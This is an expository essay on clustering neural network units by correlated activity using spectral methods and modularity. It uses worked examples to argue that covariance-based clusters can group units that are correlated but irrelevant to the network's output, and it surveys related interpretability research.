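# Spectral clustering of neurons and the problem of correlated but irrelevant features

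## How neurons are grouped by correlated activity

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, using thousands or billions of numbers set by training. Because people don't choose these numbers by hand, they don't know in advance what the parts of the finished network do. One way to find out is co-activation clustering, which groups the network's internal elements, called neurons, by how similarly they respond to the same inputs. Researchers often do this with spectral clustering, which turns the similarities into a graph and cuts the graph where its connections are weakest.

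Spectral clustering groups neurons whose activity rises and falls together, in the hope that they serve the same function. Sometimes they do, but a group of neurons can be tightly correlated without affecting the network's output, and no step of the clustering procedure checks for this.

### Units, activations and layers

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. For example, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits in *Clustering units in neural networks*. Each image is represented by 784 numbers, one per pixel. The first layer turns these into 64 numbers, the second turns those into another 64, and the last produces ten scores, one for each digit. The first two layers are called hidden layers because their numbers are neither input nor output. Each of the 64 places in a hidden layer is a unit, or neuron, and the number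 it produces for a given image is its activation. The network computes each activation by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and applying an activation function, in this case the rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a unit is a channel, which applies one small pattern detector at every position in the image and so produces a grid of numbers for each image. One can average the grid into a single activation or treat each position as a separate observation.

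Why look for groups at all, when one could study units one at a time? Sheer number is part of the answer, since a single layer may hold thousands. The better reason is that single units often turn out to be the wrong pieces. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of one image classifier from different random starting points and tried to pair each unit in one copy with a counterpart in another. In the first layer 17% of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. In the fourth layer 92% had none. Yet a weighted sum of a few units in one copy, 4.7 on average in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, predicted a unit in the other copy fairly well. What recurs from one copy to the next, in those two layers, looks more like a small set of units than a single unit. (Deeper in the network the predictions were poor, and Li and colleagues could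 not say why.)

Grouping neurons could also make a layer easier to study. If several hundred units divided into a dozen modules, each with its own function, a researcher could study the modules instead of the individual units.

### From activations to a graph

Suppose a layer has n units and a researcher runs K inputs through the network. Write h_i(x) for the activation of unit i on input x, and m_i for that unit's average over all K inputs. The covariance of units i and j is

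C_ij = (1/(K−1)) · Σ (h_i(x) − m_i)(h_j(x) − m_j), summing over the K inputs.

Each term is positive when both units are above their averages or both below, and negative when one is above and the other below. A large positive covariance means that the two rise and fall together. Its size also depends on how much each unit varies, and correlation removes that dependence:

r_ij = C_ij / √(C_ii · C_jj).

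The correlation r_ij between units i and j lies between −1 and 1. If all units have the same mean and standard deviation, the squared distance between two units' lists of activations is proportional to 1 − r_ij, so grouping units by correlation amounts to grouping those whose activations are close.

According to *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023), a review of the practice across several sciences, estimated covariances are unreliable unless the number of observations (here, inputs) far exceeds the number of variables (here, neurons). Biologists often cannot collect enough observations, but researchers who study artificial networks usually can, because they can run more inputs.

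The procedure then goes as follows.

1. Record the activation of each of the n units on each of the K inputs.
2. Compute the n × n table of covariances or correlations.
3. Make every entry non-negative, by taking absolute values or squares, and set the diagonal to zero. Call the result W, with entries w_ij.
4. Read W as a similarity graph: each unit is a point, and an edge of weight w_ij joins points i and j. The degree d_i of a unit is the sum of its edge weights. Put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, and form the normalised Laplacian, I − D⁻¹W, where I is the identity matrix.
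5. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues and set them side by side as columns. Every unit now has a row of k numbers.
6. Run k-means on the rows. This simple algorithm alternates between assigning each row to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the average of its rows.

The Laplacian is the step that needs explaining. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix merely rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Let L = D − W be the Laplacian before normalisation, and give each unit i some number f_i. von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, starts from the identity

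fᵀLf = ½ · Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)², summing over all i and j.

The right-hand side is small when units joined by heavy edges have nearly equal values. It is zero when every unit has the same value, so the lowest eigenvector is constant and carries no information. The next few eigenvectors vary from unit to unit, but as little as possible across heavy edges. If the graph consisted of k pieces with no edges between them, exactly k eigenvalues would be zero and their eigenvectors would be constant on each piece, so the eigenvectors would already identify the pieces before k-means was applied. Real graphs only approximate this case.

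### What the cut minimises

Steps 4 to 6 approximate a definite optimisation problem. For a group A, let cut(A) be the total weight of the edges that leave A, and let vol(A) be the sum of the degrees of its units. The normalised cut of a partition into groups A_1, …, A_k is

Ncut = cut(A_1)/vol(A_1) + … + cut(A_k)/vol(A_k).

A low value means that little similarity crosses between groups relative to what each group holds. The denominators matter. Without them the cheapest cut is often the one that slices off a single weakly connected unit. (Some papers, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) among them, put a factor of ½ in front of the sum. This halves every value and leaves the best partition where it was.)

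A random walker on the graph moves from unit to unit, choosing each edge with probability proportional to its weight. For two groups, A and B, the normalised cut is the probability that a walker in A leaves A in one step plus the probability that a walker in B leaves B in one step, so good clusters are those in which the walker tends to stay.

Finding the partition with the lowest normalised cut (Ncut) is NP-hard, so an exact search is impractical on large graphs. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem. If a list f represents a two-way partition by taking one suitably chosen value on A and another on B, Ncut equals fᵀLf divided by fᵀDf. Spectral clustering minimises the same ratio but lets f take any real values. Leaving aside the constant list, the minimum is reached at the eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian with the second-lowest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is at most the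 lowest possible Ncut. The real numbers must then be turned back into groups, and those groups are not guaranteed to be close to the best partition. von Luxburg describes a family of ladder-shaped graphs on which the unnormalised version of the method cuts k edges when cutting two would be enough, and k can be arbitrarily large.

### Four units worked by hand

Take four units with these correlations, the diagonal already set to zero:

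| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unit 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unit 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Unit 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

Units 1 and 3 move together, and so do units 2 and 4. Each row adds up to 1.1, so every degree is 1.1.

The list (1, −1, 1, −1) is an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 0.7, since multiplying the first row of the table by it gives −0.1 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the other rows give −0.7, 0.7 and −0.7. It is also an eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian, with eigenvalue 1 − 0.7/1.1, or about 0.364. The Laplacian's four eigenvalues are 0, 0.364, 1.818 and 1.818. With k = 2, k-means receives the row (1, 1) for units 1 and 3 and the row (1, −1) for units 2 and 4, so the groups are {1,3} and {2,4}.

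The four edges between {1,3} and {2,4} each have weight 0.1, for a total of 0.4, and each group has volume 2.2. The normalised cut is therefore 0.4/2.2 + 0.4/2.2, or about 0.364. This equals the eigenvalue, so no partition into two groups has a lower normalised cut. Splitting the units into {1,2} and {3,4} instead cuts both heavy edges, giving a crossing weight of 2.0 and a normalised cut of about 1.818. Separating one unit from the other three gives a normalised cut of about 1.333.

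The calculation used only the table, with no information about how the four units affect the network's output.

### Modularity as an alternative

Spectral clustering returns as many groups as one asks for, whether or not the graph has any. The main alternative does not need to be told the number. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, argues that a good division is one with fewer edges between groups than chance would produce, which is a stricter demand than having few. The modularity score Q makes this precise. Let T be the sum of all the degrees. Then

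Q = (1/T) · Σ (w_ij − d_i d_j / T), summing over all i and j in the same group.

The null-model term d_i d_j / T is the expected weight between i and j if edges were placed at random while every unit kept its degree. Keeping the whole graph as one group gives Q = 0, so if every division gives a negative Q, the graph is best left undivided.

For the four units, T is 4.4 and the expected weight of every pair is 1.1 × 1.1 / 4.4 = 0.275. The division into {1,3} and {2,4} scores about 0.318, {1,2} with {3,4} scores about −0.409, and splitting the graph into four single units scores −0.25. Maximising Q therefore gives two groups without the number being set in advance. Maximising Q exactly is intractable on large graphs, so Lange and colleagues started from a spectral division and then improved it by moving units at random between groups. In hidden layers of 64 units they rarely found more than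 six clusters.

The usual null model for modularity is a weak point when the edges are correlations, because it treats edges as independent and correlations are not. If two units each correlate at 0.9 with a third, they must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. *Introduction to correlation networks* points out that graphs built by thresholding correlations are therefore full of triangles even when the data are pure noise, whereas the usual null model contains few. The review recommends a different null model, which keeps the parts of the correlation matrix explained by noise and by any trend common to all the signals. It cites a study of cells in the biological clock of mice, in which this corrected version found two populations that ordinary modularity failed to separate. Lange and colleagues doubt that the standard null model suits groups of similar units, but they use it anyway.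 That seems defensible for comparing networks, which is mostly what they do (they also scored 500 untrained networks for reference), but much less so for concluding that a network has modules because its Q is above zero.

### Choices that change the groups

Covariance gives more weight than correlation to units whose activations vary widely. In the networks of Li and colleagues, the average activation differed by a factor of ten to a hundred between the most and least active units of a layer, so they chose correlation, which does not depend on scale. Lange and colleagues see a case for each. The directions in which a layer varies most may be the meaningful ones, which favours covariance, but a few highly variable units can then dominate the result. If all four units in the four-unit example have variance 1, their covariances equal their correlations. Multiplying unit 1's activations by ten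 leaves the correlations unchanged but increases its covariances with the other units tenfold, which raises the normalised cut of the division into {1,3} and {2,4} from 0.364 to about 0.66. The division survives, but it looks much less clean.

Correlations between neurons can be measured before or after the activation function, and the results can differ a lot because the rectifier sets negative values to zero. Consider two units whose weighted sums are exact opposites and follow a bell curve centred on zero. Their correlation is −1 before the rectifier but only about −0.47 after it, when one unit outputs zero whenever the other is active. A researcher who clusters absolute correlations would call the two units interchangeable in the first case and moderately similar in the second.

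Taking the absolute value of each correlation puts units that move in opposite directions into the same group. NeuroX, a software library for analysing the neurons of language models, does this by default because two oppositely correlated neurons may represent the same knowledge. The other common practice is to drop negative correlations. Both practices lose information, and sometimes the sign is itself the finding, as with the two populations in the mouse clock, which were negatively correlated with each other. Some methods keep the sign, but there are fewer of them.

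Squaring the correlations removes minus signs, but it also favours high correlations over low ones. It turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.1 into 0.01, and the normalised cut of the four-unit example drops from 0.364 to about 0.048, although the units themselves haven't changed. A hard threshold favours high correlations more crudely, by deleting every edge below some value, and there is no agreed rule for setting it. Von Luxburg reported that spectral clustering can be quite sensitive to how one builds the graph, and knew of no systematic study of this.

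A common way to choose the number of clusters is to look for a jump in the sorted eigenvalues. In the four-unit example, the second eigenvalue is 0.364 and the third is 1.818, which suggests two clusters. This rule works when the clusters are already obvious, but when they overlap, the eigenvalues rise smoothly and the rule gives no clear answer. Many researchers fix the number in advance instead.

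The correlation between two units depends on the dataset as well as on the units themselves. Geneticists face the same problem. The expression of two genes may rise and fall together across a sample because one protein regulates both, but also because the sampled individuals lived at different temperatures or because of some quirk of the laboratory. Similarly, if a set of photographs varies a lot in brightness, all the units sensitive to brightness will correlate with one another, regardless of how the network uses them.

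### Where the method came from

The idea of grouping cells by shared activity comes from neuroscience, where a neural assembly is a set of neurons that tend to be active together and may carry out a specific function. *Neuronal graphs* (Nelson and Bonner, 2020) describes how this is now usually done. A microscope records hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, or around 80,000 in a zebrafish, through calcium signals that follow their firing. Each neuron becomes a point in a graph, the correlation between two neurons becomes an edge, and weak edges are usually removed. The paper also describes a version of spectral clustering in which the points are moments of high activity, and an assembly is the average pattern across a cluster of moments.

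In 1973, Donath and Hoffman proposed using eigenvectors to divide graphs, and Fiedler connected two-way divisions with the second eigenvector of the Laplacian. Machine-learning researchers took up spectral clustering after Shi and Malik published a version based on the normalised cut in 2000.

In 2015, Li and colleagues applied spectral clustering to the units of trained image classifiers to find out whether separately trained networks learn the same things. They put the units of two networks into one graph, with edges based on correlations within and between the networks over the ImageNet validation images. They dropped weak edges (they report a threshold of 0.2), used the unnormalised Laplacian, and divided the units into 40 clusters in the first layer and 100 in each of the next four. Then they split the largest clusters again. One group joined four units of the first network with three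 of the second, and all seven responded to green objects. To check the correlation measure, they also matched individual units by mutual information, which also captures non-linear dependence, and seven of the eight best first-layer matches stayed the same.

This is good evidence that correlated units respond to similar things, but the study did not test whether they serve similar functions. Li and colleagues judged the clusters by how strongly their units correlated and by which image patches activated those units most. They did not delete a cluster to see whether the classifier got worse, though they proposed a similar experiment, removing the units with no good counterpart, for future work.

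Starting in 2020, several papers clustered trained networks as graphs. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) and *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) built the graphs from the weights between units, without using activations. The 2021 paper fixed the number of clusters at twelve and compared each network's normalised cut with those of 50 copies with shuffled weights. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* applied spectral clustering both to graphs built from weights and to graphs built from correlations between activations. In 2022, Lange and colleagues clustered units by absolute covariance and correlation and compared the results with clusters based on how units affect the output.

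## Why covariance does not show what a neuron does to the output

A network can be split in two at a hidden layer. The first part, f, turns an input x into the layer's activations, h = f(x), and the second part, g, turns those activations into the output, y = g(h). Covariances are computed from the activations alone, so they depend on the inputs and on f, but not on g. Replacing g with a function that uses only half the units, or one that always returns zero, would leave the covariances unchanged, along with the graph, eigenvectors and clusters computed from them.

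This is why Lange and colleagues call covariance an upstream measure of similarity, meaning one that compares how two units respond to inputs. A downstream measure compares how they affect the output or the loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. The same limitation applies to correlations, modularity, and any other procedure that starts from activations alone. Running more inputs doesn't help, because it only gives a better estimate of a table that does not include g.

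### The linear case

The point is easiest to see in a network without activation functions. Let W_in be the matrix of weights from the inputs to the hidden units, so that h = W_in x, and let the output be a single weighted sum, y = a_1h_1 + … + a_nh_n. The numbers a_i are the readout weights. If S is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the covariance matrix of the hidden units is

C = W_in S W_inᵀ,

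because each unit's deviation from its average is the same weighted sum of the inputs' deviations. The variance of the output is

Var(y) = Σ a_i a_j C_ij, summing over all i and j.

Raising unit i's activation by one, with the others held fixed, changes the output y by the unit's readout weight a_i. The covariances between units don't depend on the readout weights, so two networks can have the same covariances and compute different outputs.

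Conversely, networks that compute the same function can have completely different clusters. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out every way a two-layer linear network can solve a given task. One way to turn one solution into another is to multiply the input weights by any invertible matrix Q and the readout weights by its inverse. The two changes cancel, so the output is the same for every input, but the hidden covariance changes from C to Q C Qᵀ. If C is invertible, Q can be chosen to give the hidden units any invertible covariance matrix, including one in which they are all uncorrelated.

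Rectifiers restrict this freedom but leave much of it. Braun and colleagues trained a rectifier network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images, taken together, resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

### Six units and three errors

In the four-unit example, units 1 and 3 correlate at 0.9, as do units 2 and 4, and all other pairs correlate at 0.1. Every unit has variance 1, and the output is y = h_1 + h_2. The readout weights are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so only units 1 and 2 contribute to the output.

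The clusters are still {1,3} and {2,4}, each with one used unit and one unused. Of the seven ways to split four units into two groups, the one that separates used from unused units, {1,2} and {3,4}, ties for the highest normalised cut. The same table is also compatible with the output h_1 + h_3, for which the clusters would match the network's use of its units exactly.

Correlating each unit with the output does not fix this. Unit 3 has no effect on the output, yet its correlation with the output is 0.67, close to unit 1's 0.74, because unit 3 follows unit 1 and unit 1 feeds the output.

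We now add units 5 and 6, which correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.1 with the rest, and give both a readout weight of zero. Every unit now has degree 1.3. The eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian are 0, 0.462 and 0.462, followed by 1.692 three times. The jump after the third eigenvalue indicates three clusters, which are the three pairs. Each pair contributes the same amount, 0.308, to the normalised cut.

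| Cluster | Correlation within it | Readout weights | Output when the cluster is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,3} | 0.9 | 1 and 0 | h_2 |
| {2,4} | 0.9 | 1 and 0 | h_1 |
| {5,6} | 0.9 | 0 and 0 | h_1 + h_2, as before |

Adding two units that have no effect on the output raises the modularity score of the division into pairs from 0.318 with four units to 0.359 with six, so the layer looks more modular.

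The example contains three kinds of error. The group {5,6} is inert, meaning that it is a tight cluster whose removal leaves the output unchanged. The groups {1,3} and {2,4} are mixed, meaning that each joins a unit that affects the output with one that does not. Units 1 and 2, which the output adds together, are in different groups.

Ablation means setting chosen units to zero or another fixed value and observing the output. It immediately identifies the inert group but is less useful for detecting the other errors. Removing {1,3} changes the output, so a researcher might conclude that both units matter. Removing {1,3} and {2,4} in turn does not indicate that units 1 and 2 have the same role.

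### How units come to correlate without mattering

The correlations in the example were stipulated, but in real networks their most obvious source is the input. Under the formula C = W_in S W_inᵀ, correlations in S pass into the hidden layer even if the weights are untrained. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so units that read them will often correlate, whatever the next layer does with those units. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the related result that automated interpretability scores for activation patterns fail to separate trained language models from random ones, which suggests that some of the structure in activations does not require training.

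A shared driver, such as the brightness of the photographs, has the same effect. If brightness accounts for 90% of the variance in each of two units and pushes both the same way, they correlate at 0.9 even when the rest of their activity is unrelated. The next layer may use only the rest of their activity, since subtracting one unit from the other cancels the brightness.

In language models, one shared driver is the position of a token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that early-layer patterns active on a large share of tokens track position. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied four older models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the later layers, one to five of each token's 768 activations largely determined how similar its activations were to those of other tokens. These few had unusually high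 variance and correlated strongly with position and punctuation. When Timkey and van Schijndel set each of the 768 to zero in turn, the ones that dominated similarity did not dominate the models' predictions, although the mismatch was milder in BERT.

They compared tokens rather than units, but a covariance table has the same weakness. They rescaled every unit to the same variance, which amounts to using correlation instead of covariance. This rescaling does not give an inert unit any effect on the output.

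In newer models, how concentrated the variance is depends on the model and on whether one measures single dimensions or directions, which are weighted combinations of units. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the single largest dimension holds about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that one direction holds more than 90% of the variance in five middle layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model. In untrained copies given the same text, the leading direction holds 4 to 5%. The text therefore cannot fully explain the concentration, and training sometimes produces very large shared variance.

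The remaining source is plain arithmetic. In the digit classifiers of Lange and colleagues, the ten scores are weighted sums of the 64 units in the last hidden layer. Ten weighted sums can register changes in at most ten independent directions, so at least 54 directions in that layer have no effect on the scores. Activity along them can be large and correlated. No individual unit needs to be useless for this to happen, which makes the problem harder to spot than in the six-unit example. (Discarding such directions before clustering is one of the proposed fixes.)

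### An older version of the problem

Statisticians ran into the same difficulty decades earlier. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of variables varies most, called components, and ranks them by variance. Principal component regression predicts an outcome from these components instead of the original variables. By the early 1980s, several textbooks and papers had recommended keeping the components with large variance and dropping the rest. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, called this a misconception and gave four counterexamples in which low-variance components helped predict the outcome.

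The neatest example concerns airports, which need to predict the height of the cloud base. Two available measurements are the surface temperature and the dewpoint, the temperature at which the air would be saturated with water vapour. They usually rise and fall together, so their sum varies much more than their difference. But the height of the clouds depends on humidity, which the difference measures. Jolliffe tested this on data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, with sea-surface temperature as a third variable. The component that was roughly temperature minus dewpoint accounted for only 0.4% of the total variation, but it was easily the best predictor.

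The other three examples came from published work. In a chemical engineering problem with nine variables, one of the important components held 0.06% of the variance. In a forecast of the monsoon's onset from ten variables, the smallest component, which held under 1% of the variance, was the third most useful. In an economic example, two components that belonged in the regression held 0.25% and 0.04%. Mosteller and Tukey had defended the usual rule by saying that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe replied that "downright mean" examples were easy to find.

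Temperature and dewpoint behave like units 1 and 3. If the output were h_1 − h_3, it would depend only on a direction with 5% of the pair's variance. The other 95%, which makes the two units look like a natural group, would cancel out.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. The paper finds that in GPT-2, after the third block of layers, two of 768 dimensions capture 90% of the variance. Keeping only eight dimensions preserves about 95% of the variance but gives a perplexity of 3,441, which means the model predicts the next token about as badly as if it were guessing among 3,441 equally likely options. This is good evidence that low-variance directions matter, but the experiment never removed the high-variance directions, so it doesn't show that those are unimportant. The paper also reports that sensitivity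 is roughly uniform across dimensions and concludes that importance is spread broadly, but by its own formula, uniform sensitivity would make importance exactly as concentrated as variance.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) made a more direct comparison by measuring the angle between the directions relevant to a prediction and the main axes of variance in ten instruction-tuned language models. The angle averaged 84 to 87 degrees across layers and fell to 73 to 82 degrees at the final layer. The result suggests that the main axes of variance are a poor guide to what a model is about to predict. It does not show that training keeps these axes apart from the prediction-relevant directions, because two directions picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

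### Features of the activations and features of the model

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) extend the criticism from clustering to every method that analyses a layer's activations in isolation. They argue that such methods are likely to find features of the activations, which describe the activations' statistical structure, rather than features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

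In one of their examples, a network receives two numbers and computes some function of them. The pairs in the dataset all happen to lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as independent and does not use this relationship. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve, perhaps in distorted form, and may well think it important. Real datasets contain far more such relationships than a finite network can learn to use. Many of the unused ones will still appear in the activations, because activations are transformations of the data.

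Another example shows that a network can create unused structure by itself. A layer of ten rectifier units receives one number, x, and the output approximates x² by a weighted sum of the ten activations. The output depends on one direction in the ten-dimensional space of activations. The other nine are by-products of computing a smooth curve from bent straight lines. Nothing in the activations marks out the direction that matters. What marks it out is the set of readout weights. (A reader who tried the example reported that the direction can be recovered from gradients, which record how the output changes when each activation changes slightly. Gradients carry information about g.)

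With a single output, a researcher could look at the readout weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons, so the groups must overlap. Later layers might use only one of the ten directions in each group, but all ten might look meaningful to someone inspecting the inputs that activate them.

One objection from readers of the essay was that its examples are suggestive but do not prove the approach hopeless. The reply was that the title includes "may be" for this reason. Another objection was that researchers can test a feature by changing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that this provides some evidence, but in their view, anyone who needs information about later layers to identify the right features has conceded the argument.

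Interventions can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example with three hidden units. One carries the input to the output, and another is disconnected from the output. The third is dormant, meaning that it does not vary with the input, though the output would respond if it did. Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity on one input with the corresponding activity from another. Patching along the sum of the disconnected and dormant units has the same effect on the output as patching the unit that carries the input, because the disconnected unit's activity determines how far the patch pushes the dormant one. A covariance table instead misses the dormant unit, which has no variance and so no similarity to any other unit, however strongly the output would respond to it.

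Activations can therefore contain structure that the network does not use, and we cannot identify that structure from activations alone. The argument does not establish how much of it a trained network contains.

### What training might do about it

The task of predicting clouds did not shape Jolliffe's weather data, but for a hidden layer, training adjusts f and g together. Replacing only g would leave the covariance table unchanged, but in practice f is used with the g it was trained with, and may carry traces of it.

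The best reason to expect this is weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises the sum of the squared weights. If a rectifier unit has a readout weight of zero, its input weights add to the penalty without affecting the output. Weight decay therefore pushes them towards zero, and at zero the unit stops varying. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) presents a general version of this argument. Doubling a rectifier unit's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the network's function unchanged, and the penalty is lowest when the two sets of weights have equal length. In any network that fully minimises the penalised loss, each such unit's input and output weights therefore have equal length, so a unit with zero output weights also has zero input weights. In the six-unit example, units 3 to 6 would stop varying. The inert group would disappear, and the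 mixed groups would shrink to the units that the output uses.

Braun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for linear networks, where the solutions with the smallest weights contain no trace of input directions that are irrelevant to the task. Good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not favour such solutions, but robustness to noise in the weights does favour hidden activity that depends on the task. However, even the smallest-weight solutions fix the hidden activity only up to a rotation. Rotating the activity changes which units correlate, so the clusters of units can be arbitrary even in a linear network with no irrelevant activity.

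*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) gives the theory that bears most directly on covariance. It compares the matrix of average products of activations, H, with the corresponding matrix for gradients of the loss, G. During training, gradient noise expands a layer's activity and weight decay contracts it. If the two effects balance and the weights have settled, H becomes proportional to G. A direction that does not affect the loss would then have no activity, and correlated units would have related effects.

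Ziyin and colleagues checked this by correlating the entries of the two matrices, after subtracting averages and scaling each input's activations and gradients to the same length. In the last layers of an image classifier, the correlation passed 0.7 early in training and kept rising. In a six-layer language model, the match was closer than in any of their comparison cases, such as matching one part of a layer against another. The match was worse in early layers, and in their fully connected networks it improved with more weight decay. The theory predicts that activations and gradients may take impractically long to align when weight decay is low, and it covers only fully connected layers.

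Training time is also a problem for the simpler argument. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* that in a two-layer rectifier network, the imbalance between a unit's input and output weights (the difference of their squared lengths) shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where λ is the decay strength and t is training time. With λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent would need about 3.5 million steps to halve the imbalance. In their main experiment, 200 units learned a function with two sloping arms. The training loss reached its minimum at epoch 447 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the units formed tight groups only much later in the 80,000-epoch run.

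Those late groups are close to the best case for co-activation clustering. Within each group, the units' activations were nearly proportional, so the group acted as a single unit, and each group produced one arm of the function. But the output adds both groups with positive weights, so a method that compared units by their effect on the output would put all of them together. By the standard of the six-unit example, separating the groups is a split. It is a less clear-cut error than the other two, because it is also a sensible description of how the network builds the function.

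Covariance is therefore probably a fair guide in the late layers of a classifier trained for a long time with substantial weight decay. There is much less reason to trust it in early layers, under weak decay, or in language models whose variance lies mostly along a few directions. In Lange and colleagues' digit networks, training narrowed the gap between upstream and downstream clusters only slightly.

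### Irrelevant to which output, and on which inputs

Units 5 and 6 have no effect on y. Adding a second output, z = h_5 + h_6, makes them the only units that affect z, again without changing the covariance table. A group is task-irrelevant if changing its activity has no effect, or a negligible one, on a stated output over a stated set of inputs. The term has no definite meaning unless both the output and the inputs are specified.

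The choice of inputs matters because later layers are not linear. Suppose the next layer adds h_5 − 10 to y when h_5 exceeds 10, and nothing otherwise. In a dataset where h_5 stays below 10, deleting unit 5 does not change y, and the gradient of y with respect to h_5 is zero. On a new input with h_5 = 12, the unit adds 2 to y. Braun and colleagues produced a related effect in their digit classifiers by altering weights along input directions in which the training images never vary. The altered networks behaved the same on those images, but they made more errors than the originals when the researchers added noise to the inputs. Chughtai and Bushnaq report that the features they extract from activations also change a good deal with the data used to find them.

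Not everyone who studies a network wants to exclude features that do not affect its output. Lange and colleagues point out that some researchers judge a representation by what drives it, so that distinct features of the world should drive distinct sets of units. Others define a representation by its causal role in behaviour. One reader of the essay by Chughtai and Bushnaq argued that knowing which human concepts a model represents would be very valuable, even without knowing the exact form in which the model uses them. A tight cluster of brightness units that do not affect the output is still useful to someone who wants to know whether an image classifier registers brightness, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the classifier arrives at its labels.

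## Experiments and recordings in which the irrelevant activity is known

Measuring how much irrelevant activity a system carries requires knowing which activity is irrelevant, and nobody knows this for an ordinary trained network. Some researchers get around this by planting features in artificial data and training a network on a task that needs only some of them. Others study networks that have learned nothing, or delete units and count how many outputs change, or record one brain area together with another that receives its signals. None of them ran spectral clustering on the activity they measured, so their results indicate how much irrelevant correlation the method would have to handle, but not which groups it would return.

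### Features that the task does not need

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on drawings that varied independently in shape, texture and colour. Each network learned to name one of the three features and could ignore the other two. Hermann and Lampinen then froze the network and trained a linear classifier, called a decoder, to recover a chosen feature from one layer's activations. Each feature had seven possible values, so chance accuracy was 14.3%.

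Even from untrained networks, decoders recovered all three features above chance, and recovered colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Training made the needed feature easier to recover, unless decoding accuracy was already at ceiling. It made the unneeded features harder to recover, but decoders still recovered them above chance. In AlexNet, the unneeded features were easiest to recover from the last convolutional layer and became harder to recover in later layers.

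The same thing happened with pictures of large letters built from small copies of another letter. Decoders reached more than 60% accuracy on the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet, compared with 4.3% by chance among 23 letters.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained a small network on lists of 32 binary numbers. Half of each list carried a simple feature, and the other half carried a feature that depended on a combination of two inputs. A decoder trained on the last hidden layer could recover a single input with about 80% accuracy (chance is 50%), even when the feature in that half of the list did not predict the label. Complicated combinations of inputs were much harder to recover. Networks seem to retain simple irrelevant information through their layers but mostly never compute complicated irrelevant features.

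The image classifiers were trained with a weight decay of 0.0001, but for only 90 passes over 3,430 images, which is fewer than 5,000 steps. Weight decay works slowly, so it is not surprising that the unneeded features remained.

In another version of the drawings, colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. AlexNet relied mainly on colour, and in two of the three layers examined, shape became harder to recover than before training. A network can therefore make little use of a feature that predicts the label perfectly, and a researcher who judged units by how well they track the label would miss this.

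Decoding has two weaknesses as a measure of the problem. First, a decoder can pick up a faint signal as well as a strong one, so a feature it recovers perfectly may contribute very little to the covariances between units. Second, the unneeded features were irrelevant to the correct label but may still have affected the network's output. Hermann and Lampinen did not remove the colour signal from a shape classifier to see whether its answers changed.

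### Equal roles and unequal variance

Clustering depends more on how strong a signal is than on whether a decoder can find it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) measured signal strength for features that a network does need. They trained a network with four hidden layers to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. By the end of training, the network answered both perfectly on examples it had not seen.

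Both answers are weighted sums of the same 64 units in the last hidden layer. To measure how strongly the layer represents a feature, the researchers predicted every unit's activation from the feature's value alone and calculated what share of the layer's total variance the predictions accounted for. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues report in *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, that the easy feature accounted for more than 50% and the hard feature for only about 5%.

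The weaker signal was no less important to the network's output. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference in activation between inputs with and without a feature, then added multiples of it to the network's activations or subtracted them. This flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input and didn't affect the other answer, except when the change was extremely large. Flipping the hard answer took a smaller change than flipping the easy one.

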